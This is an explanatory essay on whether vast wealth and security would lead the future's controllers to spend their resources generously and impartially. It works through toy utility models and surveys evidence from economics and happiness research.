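# Would abundance and security make those who control the future generous and impartial?

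## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Writers on the long-term future ask how good the coming millions or billions of years are likely to be if humans or their descendants survive and spread beyond the Earth. Somebody will decide how to use the resources of that period, which are far larger than anything people command now. Some of these writers think the deciders would probably be kind, because they would be so rich and safe that they could be kind while giving up almost nothing they want for themselves. These writers do not expect human nature to improve much.

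The claim is that people who lack nothing and fear nobody will spend most of what they have for the good of others.

An early version of the claim comes from Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He observed that people's concern seems to widen towards everyone once they have dealt with their basic needs. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, but mainly because people who care about the distant future save and plan for it, and so come to hold most of the influence over time. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper on government in a world with machines far more capable than people, illustrated the effect of wealth with a planner who cares mostly about what human consumers want and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In an extravagantly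 rich one she acts against it, however slight her concern, because doing so takes so little from the things she cares about more.

The simplest statement of the claim is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They suggest that once AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society goes would be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, and that with so much wealth, even a weak wish to promote the good would lead someone to spend nearly everything on it. They think this is a reason to expect a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends than now, but not a strong reason to expect most resources to. A surprising number of their early readers, though, thought that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what makes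 the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about.

### Who the controllers might be

The controllers are the people, few or many, who decide how to use the resources of the long-term future. If everyone holds a share, through votes or property, then the values of ordinary people determine most of the outcome, and the claim is about what an ordinary person would do with an enormous fortune.

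Those who control the future could also be a rich minority. Scott Alexander's blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes one way this could happen. Once machines do all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by talent or effort. Everyone has equally good investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when human work stopped paying. In another post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he tells anxious professionals that they would be fine anyway. His reason is that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so at worst everyone else would own a moon in one of his galaxies.

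Ten per cent is far less than "most". It is much easier to argue that some of the rich would give something than that they would give most of what they have, and an argument for the first does not establish the second. It is also not inevitable that a rich minority ends up in control. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 reply to a scenario in which some people buy up other people's galaxies, points out that somebody would first have to choose to let people sell their claims to galaxies.

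In the limiting case of concentration, as Bostrom et al. describe it, one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, considers what a person who used AI to seize the world would be like, and finds reasons for both worry and hope. People willing to seize power are probably worse than average, being more self-obsessed and callous. But many bad people behave badly because they gain from it, and someone who already leads the world, with amazing technology and material plenty, has less to gain. With a single ruler, the outcome depends on one person's character. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the right moral view.

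### Why the answer matters

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that self-replicating spacecraft could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough to support about 10^35 human lives, if there are no other civilisations out there. The preferences of whoever controls those stars will determine whether they support flourishing lives, are used to build monuments or go unused.

MacAskill (2025) illustrates what is at stake in *Better Futures*. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that wipes out nearly all future value, and the future that follows would be 10% as good as the best one within reach. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the best future's value (20 percentage points times 10%). Making the surviving future as good as it could be would add 72% (the 80% chance times the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much.

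But if controllers would become generous and impartial of their own accord, the 10% figure is too low, and the main task is to get there safely. Christiano reasoned this way. He expected altruism to win out, so he worried more about disruptions than about changing what people value, but he said he would worry about values if he thought altruism was unlikely to win. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is below 1% of what it could be. He now says 5% to 10%, after weighing several arguments of this kind. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines Christiano's argument premise by premise and reaches a more doubtful conclusion, that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

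### Generous without being impartial

Abundance means resources so large that the controllers' ordinary wants take only a tiny fraction of them, so it depends on the wants as well as the resources. Someone with an income of $1 billion a year has abundance if their whole idea of a good life costs $1 million a year, but not if they want their own moon.

Security means freedom from any serious threat to the controllers' lives, wealth or position. A person can have either abundance or security without the other. An ambitious brother may still overthrow a king with a full treasury, and a retired clerk on a reliable state pension is fairly safe without being rich. The claim requires security as well as abundance because a frightened person can always use more wealth, for example to pay for another regiment or store another year's grain.

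Generosity is the share of their resources that people spend for the sake of others. A nurse who gives away $2,000 of a $40,000 salary is therefore more generous than a magnate who gives away $10 million of $1 billion. Impartiality is giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, including strangers, animals and beings who do not exist yet.

Few people are as generous as a man who has $200 million and gives half of it to his old school. But the school already had good teachers and warm classrooms, and his money buys it a theatre and a boathouse. He chose its pupils because he once went there. The same sum could have gone to children with no school at all, whose interest in an education is at least as strong.

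People do not generally regard their partiality as a mistake they want corrected. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner while suspecting that, after countless years of careful ethical thought, they could no longer justify giving the partner's interests special importance. Few people in that position would decide against buying the present. So three things need to be measured separately: how much controllers would give, to whom, and how much good a given share would do. Even a small share could do a lot of good, because a small fraction of a fortune that spans galaxies is still immense.

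### Wants that run out and wants that do not

Economists use the word "utility" for how well a person's wants are satisfied, and "marginal utility" for what one more unit of something adds. To a hungry man the first plate of food is worth a great deal, the second is pleasant, and the fifth is one he would rather not eat. Housing works the same way, though the gains shrink more slowly. Moving from a tent to a dry room changes a family's life, and a bedroom for each child is a real gain, but a fortieth room adds very little. Economists call this pattern, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before, diminishing returns.

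Suppose the owner of the house also has a mild wish to see strangers decently housed. While his own children sleep in a tent, he spends nothing on that wish. By the time he is considering a fortieth room, he would much rather spend the money on housing strangers. He cares about them exactly as much as he did before, but his other wants have become weaker. This example contains the whole argument from abundance, and a simple formal model makes it exact.

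The argument works only if the value people get from more resources changes in the right way for each of their wants. A satiable preference is a want that soon adds little when more resources go into it. The desire for oxygen is satiable, since someone with enough air gains almost nothing from having more. A linear preference is a want for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live well may have a linear preference, because the second million good lives matter to him as much as the first million.

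Linear preferences need not be altruistic, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several that are not. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss for himself twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more blissful copies of himself, or collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. He might want more shrines to his own image, larger works of art than a rival has, or the unlimited spread of one ideology. One such want is enough to make a person insatiable overall. If Anyone Builds It's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives the example of someone whose desire for oxygen can be satisfied but who also has another desire that cannot. Taken strictly, then, the argument predicts that vast resources will go to whichever want levels off most slowly, and it is a further assumption that this will be a want for other people's good.

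### The steps

The claim therefore needs several things to be true together.

1. The controllers' wants for themselves run out. This has to hold for all of those wants, since one linear want is enough to absorb everything. The evidence that bears on it is what people buy as they grow richer, whether extra money goes on improving the lives of people who already have plenty, and what new technology might offer a very rich person to want.

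2. Some concern for others remains, and it does not run out as quickly. This is easy to overlook, because concern can be satiable too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a person who thinks the future is about as good as it can get so long as he, his friends and his family live well and the rest is not abject. Such a person has real concern for others, and a small town's budget would exhaust it. The amounts that the richest people now give away are the most direct test. Another is whether people who each care only a little still manage to pay for things that all of them want.

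3. The concern reaches beyond the controller's own group. A ruler who gives 80% of his wealth, and 95% of that to his own nation, leaves 4% for everyone else. Records of who receives large gifts bear on this, as do surveys that compare the values of secure and insecure societies, and the history of whose interests people took seriously as their economies grew.

4. Power does not wear the concern away. Psychologists test this with experiments on wealth and authority, and historians can look at rulers who had large revenues and little to fear.

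Each step can fail in a different way. If the people who control the future never run out of wants for themselves, they will spend everything on shrines and private galaxies. If they care only about their own group, they will be generous only to that group, as the school's benefactor was.

Nobody in this evidence has had full abundance or security. A person with $1 billion is ten thousand times richer than a household with $100,000, and the argument concerns people at least hundreds or thousands of times richer than that. Billionaires also still face lawsuits, taxes and old age. If today's rich turn out to give little, a defender of the argument can reply, with some force, that they are not yet rich or safe enough. That reply is weaker if the share of wealth people give doesn't rise with wealth anywhere in the range reached so far.

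## Why might vast wealth make altruism cheap?

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse rest their argument on the point at which a rich person values another dollar spent on himself less than another dollar spent on someone else, and so spends the extra dollars on others. A man with a 39-room house has reached that point if he would rather house strangers than add a fortieth room.

Vast wealth makes altruism cheap in the sense that the donor gives up less to help others. A hospital costs the same to build, but a richer donor sacrifices less to pay for it. A teacher who pays for a stranger's operation goes without a holiday, and perhaps a car, while a trillionaire can pay for a million operations without giving up anything she would notice.

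The argument works even if people care very little about others, provided that their concern takes the right form. Three imaginary people with simple preferences show how much the form matters.

### Ruth, whose concern never levels off

Ruth's satisfaction is ln(c) + εa, where c is the number of dollars she spends on herself, a is the number she spends on others, and ε is one billionth. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly as c grows. Each doubling of c adds about 0.69, whether Ruth goes from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. Every dollar she spends on others adds one billionth, no matter how many she has already spent on them. A note to the Forethought paper puts the argument in this same form, which economists call quasilinear because only one of its terms is linear.

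With $40,000 to spend, Ruth gives nothing. Another dollar spent on herself adds 1/c to her satisfaction, where c is the amount she already spends on herself. At $40,000, that is 25,000 times the one billionth she gets from giving a dollar away. But 1/c shrinks as c grows, and once she spends $1 billion on herself, it is down to one billionth. Beyond that point giving adds more to her satisfaction, so she keeps the first $1 billion and gives away the rest. If she has $2 billion she gives half, and if she has $1 trillion she gives 99.9%.

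If she cared ten times less, she would keep $10 billion of a $1 trillion fortune and still give away 99%. If she cared a hundred times less, she would give 90%. The strength of her concern determines how rich she must be before she starts giving, but it has little effect on the share she gives once she is far richer than that. Unless ε were exactly zero, she would start giving at some level of wealth.

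Bostrom and colleagues made this last point well before Forethought did, in a paper whose first version dates from 2016, and they named the attitude "epsilon-magnanimity". They drew a more modest conclusion from it, though. They had satiable values in mind, such as a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every human being. For 7.6 billion people, that would cost about $300 trillion a year, more than twice what the world produced in 2017. Once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times, which takes about six doublings, it would cost 5% of output, and the world could afford it without anyone becoming kinder. They therefore think that what matters most in a very rich world is that the level of altruism isn't zero. In an extreme case, they suggest, it might not matter much whether a super-rich state gave 0.1% or 10%.

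This claim is weaker than saying that controllers would spend most of their wealth on others. Ruth spends most of hers on others because she always wants more done for them. A ruler with satiable values would pay for everyone's income and then stop, leaving 95% of the economy for other things.

Bostrom and colleagues also restrict their argument to values that meet little or no opposition and lose out today only because they cost something. They need this restriction because wealth makes it as cheap to act on faint malice as on faint kindness. If Ruth's second term measured spending on making a group she mildly disliked miserable, she would spend 99.9% of her trillion on that group's misery.

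### Tom, whose concern levels off too

Tom's satisfaction is ln(c) + 0.05·ln(a), where c is what he keeps for himself and a is what he gives to others. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction in both cases, but giving has a twentieth of the weight. Another dollar for himself adds 1/c, and another dollar for others adds 0.05/a. He is most satisfied when these are equal, which happens when he gives five cents for every dollar he keeps, or 4.8% of his money. That share stays the same however rich he becomes, so he gives $2,000 if he has $42,000 and about $48 billion if he has $1 trillion.

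At ordinary incomes, Tom is much more generous than Ruth, who gives nothing. When each has $1.05 billion, both give $50 million, so those gifts alone would not distinguish them. But if each then received another billion dollars, Ruth would give away all of it and Tom would give away $48 million.

Tom's preferences are plausible. He may want to be someone who does his part, and the first clinic he pays for satisfies that wish more than the fortieth. Rich people today give more like Tom than like Ruth. Forethought estimates that billionaires' philanthropy equals about 6% of what their fortunes would earn in a year at a 5% return, and takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not raise the share much. The evidence is weak because someone who starts giving only once their wealth reaches $10 trillion gives nothing today and could still give nearly everything later.

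The share Ruth gives would approach 100% even if her concern were not perfectly linear, as long as it leveled off more slowly than her wants for herself. Suppose the second term were 0.00001·√a, so that giving four times as much was worth twice as much to her. She would then give 2.4% of $1 billion, 82% of $1 trillion and 99.4% of $1,000 trillion. With preferences like these, the share rises gradually over a wide range of wealth, so one would expect billionaires to already give a larger share than millionaires.

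### Victor, who also collects galaxies

Victor cares about others as much as Ruth does, but he also wants to own galaxies. His satisfaction is ln(c) + εa + δg, where g is the dollars he spends on galaxies and δ (delta) is two billionths. He gets as much satisfaction from the hundredth galaxy as from the first.

He stops spending on ordinary comforts at $500 million, where the value of another dollar of comfort, 1/c, has fallen to two billionths. Every further dollar is worth two billionths to him if he buys galaxies with it and one billionth if he gives it away, so he spends the rest on galaxies. With $1 trillion, that comes to $999.5 billion. He would still give nothing away if his fortune were a million times larger.

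Victor would still give nothing if galaxies pleased him only 1% more than helping people, rather than twice as much. If they pleased him 1% less, he would give on Ruth's scale. When two wants both stay linear, all the money goes to the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger. Real people get bored, and most would probably spread their money around a little. Even so, Victor and Ruth have the same fortune and the same regard for strangers, yet he gives nothing and she gives 99.9%. A vast fortune goes mostly to whichever want levels off most slowly, but its size doesn't affect which want that is.

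Prices matter somewhat, because ε and δ measure satisfaction per dollar. If a new technology let each dollar help ten times as many strangers, Victor's ε would rise to ten billionths and he would stop buying galaxies. Cheaper galaxies would have the opposite effect. Forethought expects advanced technology to give people more ways to spend money on themselves, which is another reason it is cautious about the billionaires.

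### How much of the argument survives

For some wants, each extra unit is worth more than the last, and Forethought counts these among the wants that could take most of the resources of the cosmos. A collector who cares mainly about completing the set has such a want, and would use up a fortune even more readily than Victor.

Ideology is a harder case than galaxy-collecting because people can pursue it believing they are being generous. A woman who wants a temple of her faith on every habitable planet may live simply and spend almost all she has on what she believes is good for others. Wealth lets her build the temples but gives her no reason to ask whether she is right. Forethought adds that even people who do ask may reach different answers, so even if everyone spent altruistically, many people could still fund incompatible things.

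Altruists may be a minority even among people with linear wants. Very few people today care about anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. This is partly because nobody is yet rich enough to find out what they would want with a galaxy. As people grow richer, many who now seem to have modest tastes will turn out to have a want that does not level off, and Forethought also thinks that long reflection with the help of machines might lead more people to such wants. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the population at large. If one person in a thousand were an altruist in Forethought's sense, altruists would be one in a hundred of the people competing for the galaxies.

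Growing rich also makes people harder to bargain with. While Victor has only $100,000, he would take $500 million for himself over a claim to $4 billion worth of galaxies, because the money adds 8.5 to his satisfaction and the galaxies add 8. Someone who wanted those galaxies for a better purpose could buy his claim for an eighth of its price. Once he has the $500 million, he will give up any further galaxies only at full price. Forethought argues more generally that, in negotiations over the future, people with preferences of this kind might be content now with goods that give them less and less extra satisfaction, but will be harder to satisfy once they are rich. On this reasoning, abundance could make agreement harder, and it would be better to reach agreements with people like Victor before they grow rich.

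MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised the paper in an online forum post, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* A reader with the username OscarD replied with a different defence of wealth. He suggested that people who are richer, happier and wiser have more time and mental energy to think about ethics and act on it, and that ending the worst childhood deprivation would leave fewer people who grow up to behave very badly. If he is right, wealth changes what people want, a possibility that none of the three models includes, and Tom might slowly come to want what Ruth wants. OscarD granted, as evidence against his view, that wealth and charitable giving are not much correlated.

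Moorhouse agreed up to a point, but replied that for the ultra-wealthy, thinking about ethics still competes with other ways to spend free time, and that social competition still affects how they behave. He also pointed out that as a society grows richer, the changes that make it cheaper to help others mostly make it cheaper for those others to help themselves. By the time Ruth can afford to feed every stranger, the strangers can probably afford to feed themselves, and much of the good her fortune might have done will have happened without her. Moorhouse made an exception for animals, which get no richer when people do. So the beings who most need a controller's generosity in a rich world are likely to be those with no money or bargaining power of their own, and whether they receive it depends on how impartial the controller is.

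### Who ends up with the money

Ruth, Tom and Victor each have fixed wants and receive ever larger fortunes. Christiano's 2013 argument is about who ends up with the fortunes.

Investors who are willing to wait earn more than those who are not, and eventually they own much of the world's wealth. Christiano saw the same tendency in politics and reproduction. People who care how their country will be governed in a hundred years will use their influence to shape that, while others use theirs to win this year. People who care about the future may also have more children as a way to shape it. Over a long enough period, he argued, self-interested desires will die out, because people who act on them use up resources that patient people accumulate.

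A small calculation shows how quickly patient savers could come to own most wealth. Suppose all investments return 5% a year. Most people spend enough that their wealth grows by 1% a year, while a patient minority, which starts with 1% of all wealth, lets its own grow by 4%. The minority owns 16% of everything after 100 years, 78% after 200 years, and more than 98% after 300 years. This happens without anyone changing their mind or the minority taking anything from others. It also makes records of giving harder to interpret, because someone saving to help people in the year 2300 may appear ungenerous in this year's figures.

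Christiano argued that, despite this selection, patient altruists do not already own the world because people cannot copy their values. Children grow up with values of their own. A foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff from the general population, and their outlook gradually replaces the founder's. He thought that machine intelligence could remove this obstacle by letting one generation directly choose the values of the next.

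He guessed that once short-term wants had fallen away, people's remaining values would look much like the moral views they already profess. He thought the result would be worse than his own ideal by a factor of perhaps ten, and probably not a thousand. He also thought altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

The main reply is that patience can serve any goal. Forethought points out that people who don't discount the future may care only about their own future, or may be devoted to a mistaken ideology. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to expect many selfish patient people. At present, death does much to link patience with altruism, because anyone who saves for the year 2500 must be saving for someone else. If technology lets people live for thousands of years, or store their minds and wait, then selfish people will also have a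 reason to save for the distant future. Christiano limited his claim to a narrow idea of personal identity, and it may hold within that limit. Selection would still weaken the desire for immediate pleasures, but not a very long-lived person's desire to own more and more.

*Should we expect the future to be good* models the ideological kind of patience with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate for everybody. A group that spreads faster than average gains share. In the paper's example, well-meaning people who care about the long term start at 1% of the population. If they spread 50% faster than everyone else, they reach 60% after ten years.

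The paper then adds a group of fanatics who also care about the distant future. They start with a share of only 0.2%. Their rate is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the well-meaning group and 1 for the rest. The well-meaning group's share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Continuing the same equation gives the fanatics about 70% after ten steps and 99% after twenty.

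These rates are invented. According to the paper, it is implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster, and equally implausible that the well-meaning would always outpace every such group. Fanatical movements have tended to grow quickly when people were frightened and uncertain, as in Germany in the 1930s, so security matters in a way that the abundance argument leaves out. If the controllers and everyone around them had nothing to fear, fanatics would lose much of their advantage in winning converts. They would keep their full advantage as savers, though, because a fanatic can invest as patiently as anyone.

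Caring about the distant future may even reduce a person's influence over it. The paper argues that people who take the long term seriously have more reason to worry about how much is at stake, how little they know about the effects of their actions, and whether their present values are right. So they will hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. By contrast, a ruler who rewrites a constitution to stay in office may shape the next thousand years without having thought about them.

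Selection also needs time, as Forethought notes, and it won't have enough if people soon make decisive choices that last. In the calculation above, the patient minority still owned less than a fifth of the wealth after a century. Trade could speed up the shift toward patient owners. Someone who cares only about the next fifty years should be willing to sell, for very little, his claim to a galaxy that his ships cannot reach for a million years. Patient altruists would bid for it, but so would every Victor who expects to be alive when the ships arrive.

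## Do self-interested wants run out?

Ruth, Tom and Victor lose interest in their own comforts as they grow richer because their formulas are written that way. Whether real people behave like this is an old question in economics. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, so a cold man wants a coat even if everyone else is cold too. They feel relative needs only if meeting those needs makes them feel superior to others. Keynes thought people might satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and turn their energies elsewhere, but that relative needs might never run out, because they rise with the general standard of living.

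In 1930, Keynes forecast that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four to eight times within a century, and suggested that people would then share the remaining work by working fifteen hours a week. He also anticipated the argument from abundance, since he expected that people would still have good reason to strive for others once they no longer had reason to strive for themselves.

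The hundred years covered by Keynes's forecast end in 2030. Growth in rich countries has come close to what he predicted, but a full-time job there still takes more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. Some of the extra work may go into keeping up with the neighbours. Some of it pays for things his readers could not have wanted, such as brain scans and cheap flights, and absolute needs may persist for a long time as new goods of that kind appear. Keynes found the rich of his day a depressing guide to the future. He thought most people with an independent income and no duties had failed to find a good use for their freedom, though he trusted everyone else to do better.

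### How much people say they want

Economists usually assume that people's wants have no limit. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) tested this assumption by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (Bain, 2022) explains that the researchers had people choose a prize in an imaginary lottery because they worried that people would ask for less if they thought about the long hours, risks or crimes it might take to get rich. The smallest prize was $10,000, and each of the others was ten times the one before, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds, so choosing a smaller one didn't improve anyone's chances.

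Someone with unlimited wants should choose the $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country did. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. At a 5% return, $10 million pays $500,000 a year, which is enough for a very comfortable life but tiny beside what the people who control the long-term future would have. If people meant what they answered, most of them would run out of wants for themselves long before they had that much.

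But the same answers are a problem for the argument from abundance. Ruth would have chosen the $100 billion too, because she could have given away whatever she did not need. Most people passed up $99.99 billion or more that would have cost them nothing and could have housed millions of strangers. The question was about their own ideal life, so many probably never thought of giving the money away. Even so, a wish to help strangers does not seem to readily make people want a larger fortune.

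People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. But when they ranked their values, they put no more weight on helping others than everyone else did. They were younger on average, more likely to live in cities, and valued power, success and independence more. Such people are presumably more likely than most to seek and gain control of vast resources, so the majority who chose smaller prizes may be a poor guide to what those in control would want.

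In *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) analyzed 16 years of survey data on 11,865 Americans. Other researchers had used selected parts of the data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. In the full data, about a third of people reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer wants on average. This is evidence that ordinary earners' economic wants can be satisfied. It doesn't show whether the same is true of people with $100 million, because a national survey of that size reaches very few of them.

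### Does happiness level off?

People may want money that does nothing for them, so psychologists have also asked whether extra income stops making people happier. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily telephone survey of Americans, which asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot or felt sad. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising, although people's overall judgement of their lives kept improving with income.

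Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He asked 33,391 employed Americans, on their phones at random moments, how they felt right then on a sliding scale from very bad to very good. Each doubling of income went with the same rise in happiness above $80,000 as below it. He suspected the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. More than 70% of answers from the poorest people were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling, which left little room for richer people to score higher.

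Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers mediating. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found a plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, whose happiness stopped improving above about $100,000. The three suggested that beyond that income, money cannot do much more to relieve miseries such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. All these effects were small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. In the 2010 data, quadrupling someone's income made about as much difference as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

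The lack of a plateau is less of a problem for the argument from abundance than it may seem, because happiness in these data rises with the logarithm of income. Going from $15,000 to $250,000 takes about four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over one point. If the pattern held far beyond the data, going from $250,000 to $1 billion a year would add about 15 points, and a second billion would add just over one. Happiness that rises this slowly behaves like a satiable want, as Ruth's wants for herself do.

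Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared his American sample with 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans and 2,129 millionaires. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

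That is a large difference, but the comparison is rough. Killingsworth published the study himself (BNN Bloomberg, *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds*, 2024), and earlier researchers had collected the data on the rich. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,129 millionaires in 17 countries. Their average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across fortunes from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. So the large gap is between ordinary earners and millionaires, with very little difference between small and large fortunes.

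These studies also don't show that money makes people happy. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the joint reanalysis did not control for anything else that might affect both income and happiness. For example, cheerful people may earn more. They add that the least happy people at $50,000 and the least happy at $200,000 are different people, so the data can't show what a raise would do for any of them.

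In Killingsworth's 2021 data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. If control is much of what people get from money, someone who controlled the future and was already completely secure might want further wealth less than today's rich do. The objection about cause and effect applies here too, since people who feel in control may also earn more.

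### Why the rich go on accumulating

Donnelly and colleagues also asked 2,026 people worth at least $1 million how much more wealth they would need to move up one point on a ten-point happiness scale. Of these, 37% said no increase would do it, 22% said double their wealth, and 18% said 50% more. People who named some increase, and who were not already at 9 or 10, then said how much they would need to be extremely happy. The most common answer was ten times their present wealth (27%), followed by five times (25%) and double (23%).

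The answers followed the same pattern at every level of wealth. A woman with $2 million might think $10 million would make her perfectly happy, while a man who has $10 million might well say he needs $50 million. Both probably expect too much, since people with five or ten times as much wealth were hardly happier. The average happiness of the wealth groups ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 out of ten. The 37% who said no increase would help are hard to interpret, because they may have enough already or their problems may be ones money can't fix.

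The rich keep much of their money, which is odd if having more does so little for them. In standard models, people save to spend later or to let their heirs spend. The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998) that neither motive can explain how much the richest households save. He concluded that the simplest explanation is that they want wealth for its own sake, or that unspent wealth gives them something else, such as power or status, that makes them behave the same way.

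In Carroll's model, the satisfaction of owning wealth levels off more slowly than the satisfaction of spending it, so as a fortune grows, its owner leaves a larger share unspent. If the square-root version of Ruth's formula applied to wealth kept rather than money given, someone with $1 trillion would leave 82% of it unspent, and strangers would get nothing. Today a fortune passes to someone else when its owner dies, but an owner who could live for thousands of years might keep it for that long.

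Keynes distinguished the love of money as a possession from the love of what money can buy, and thought later generations would regard the first as a kind of mental illness. He conceded that many people would still pursue wealth in an age of plenty, but expected everyone else to stop applauding them. If the rich hoard mainly for status, losing that admiration would weaken their motive. It would do much less to change someone who wants power or simply likes owning things.

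Long life is another use for money that may not lose its appeal. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007) argued that extra consumption within a year soon adds little to a person's well-being. An extra year of life brings another year of meals, friends and holidays, and the richer a person is, the better that year will be. So as people grow richer, it makes sense for them to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Hall and Jones calculated that the best share for the United States would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

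### Centuries, copies and galaxies

Hall and Jones were thinking of medicine that adds a few years at the end of life. The want for more years could become linear if technology let people buy centuries. But a person can live only one year at a time, which limits how much he can spend this way.

Bostrom and colleagues' estimate of 10^35 human lives, divided equally among ten billion people, comes to roughly 10^25 lifetimes each. Astronomers expect stars to keep shining for about 100 trillion years. Someone who lived in ordinary comfort for all of that time would use the resources of 10^12 century-long lives, or one part in ten trillion of their share. If they lived a thousand times more lavishly, they would still use only one part in ten billion.

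To use up the rest on himself, he would have to want something besides time, such as copies of himself, since any number of them can live at once. It is unclear how many people would want copies, because many would regard a copy as somebody else. Satisfying this want might also do more good than satisfying most selfish wants. If a copy is conscious and happy, its life counts as much as a stranger's, so a man who filled his galaxies with happy copies of himself might do a great deal of good without meaning to.

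Technology could also change how quickly pleasures fade. The human body limits how much food a person can enjoy, and boredom seems to come from how human brains work. Forethought expects people to be able to alter their own nature drastically, and suggests that some might turn themselves into software and modify it. A person who could switch off boredom might never get enough of a pleasure that would otherwise have satisfied him. He could also make himself content with a cottage. His choice would depend on what he wanted beforehand, and Forethought does not expect advice from wise machines to change his wants much. Someone who cares only about himself would use the advice to get more of what he already wants.

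Nobody has yet been able to collect galaxies or build shrines on a thousand planets, so evidence about these wants has to come from smaller collections. Collectors today usually want things that others lack. A rare stamp would lose most of its appeal if every household had one. This kind of want is positional, because the collector values having more than others. Victor's want is linear, and he would enjoy his galaxies just as much if nobody else existed. Few collectors today may be like him, but one such person among a small number of controllers would be enough to take up a large part of the future.

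### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that selfish wants will continue to dominate. He argues that if engineers learn to make AI systems do what people intend, people will use them to raise their own consumption rather than to pursue goals such as maximising pleasure in the universe. He considers most economic agents selfish because people spend the vast majority of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. He also argues that consumers' wants determine what an economy produces, and that few consumers care to revise their wants through philosophical reflection. He therefore expects ordinary consumption, some of which may be by AI systems, to shape the future more than moral ideals do.

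People who make the argument from abundance add that economic competition favours those who are good at accumulating resources, but leaves them free to choose how to use those resources once the competition is over. Barnett doubts that selfish wants ever run out. He notes that people today are much richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give a larger share of their income to charity, though he grants that the question isn't settled.

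People's spending on themselves today is weak evidence for Barnett's conclusion, because Ruth also spends everything on herself at $40,000 a year. The comparison with their ancestors is better evidence. Incomes have risen many times over, and if the share people give has stayed about the same, people are more like Tom, whose share never changes, than like Ruth. But nearly all of that growth happened at incomes far below the level where Ruth would start to give.

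### Rivalry over rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 staff, students and teachers at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others. Relative position mattered most to people for good looks and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

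These were hypothetical choices at one university. *Money and happiness*, a paper on inequality with a title similar to that of Killingsworth's 2024 study, reports survey evidence that supports the same conclusion. Income and happiness are more closely correlated where incomes are more unequal, as one would expect if part of what money buys is rank.

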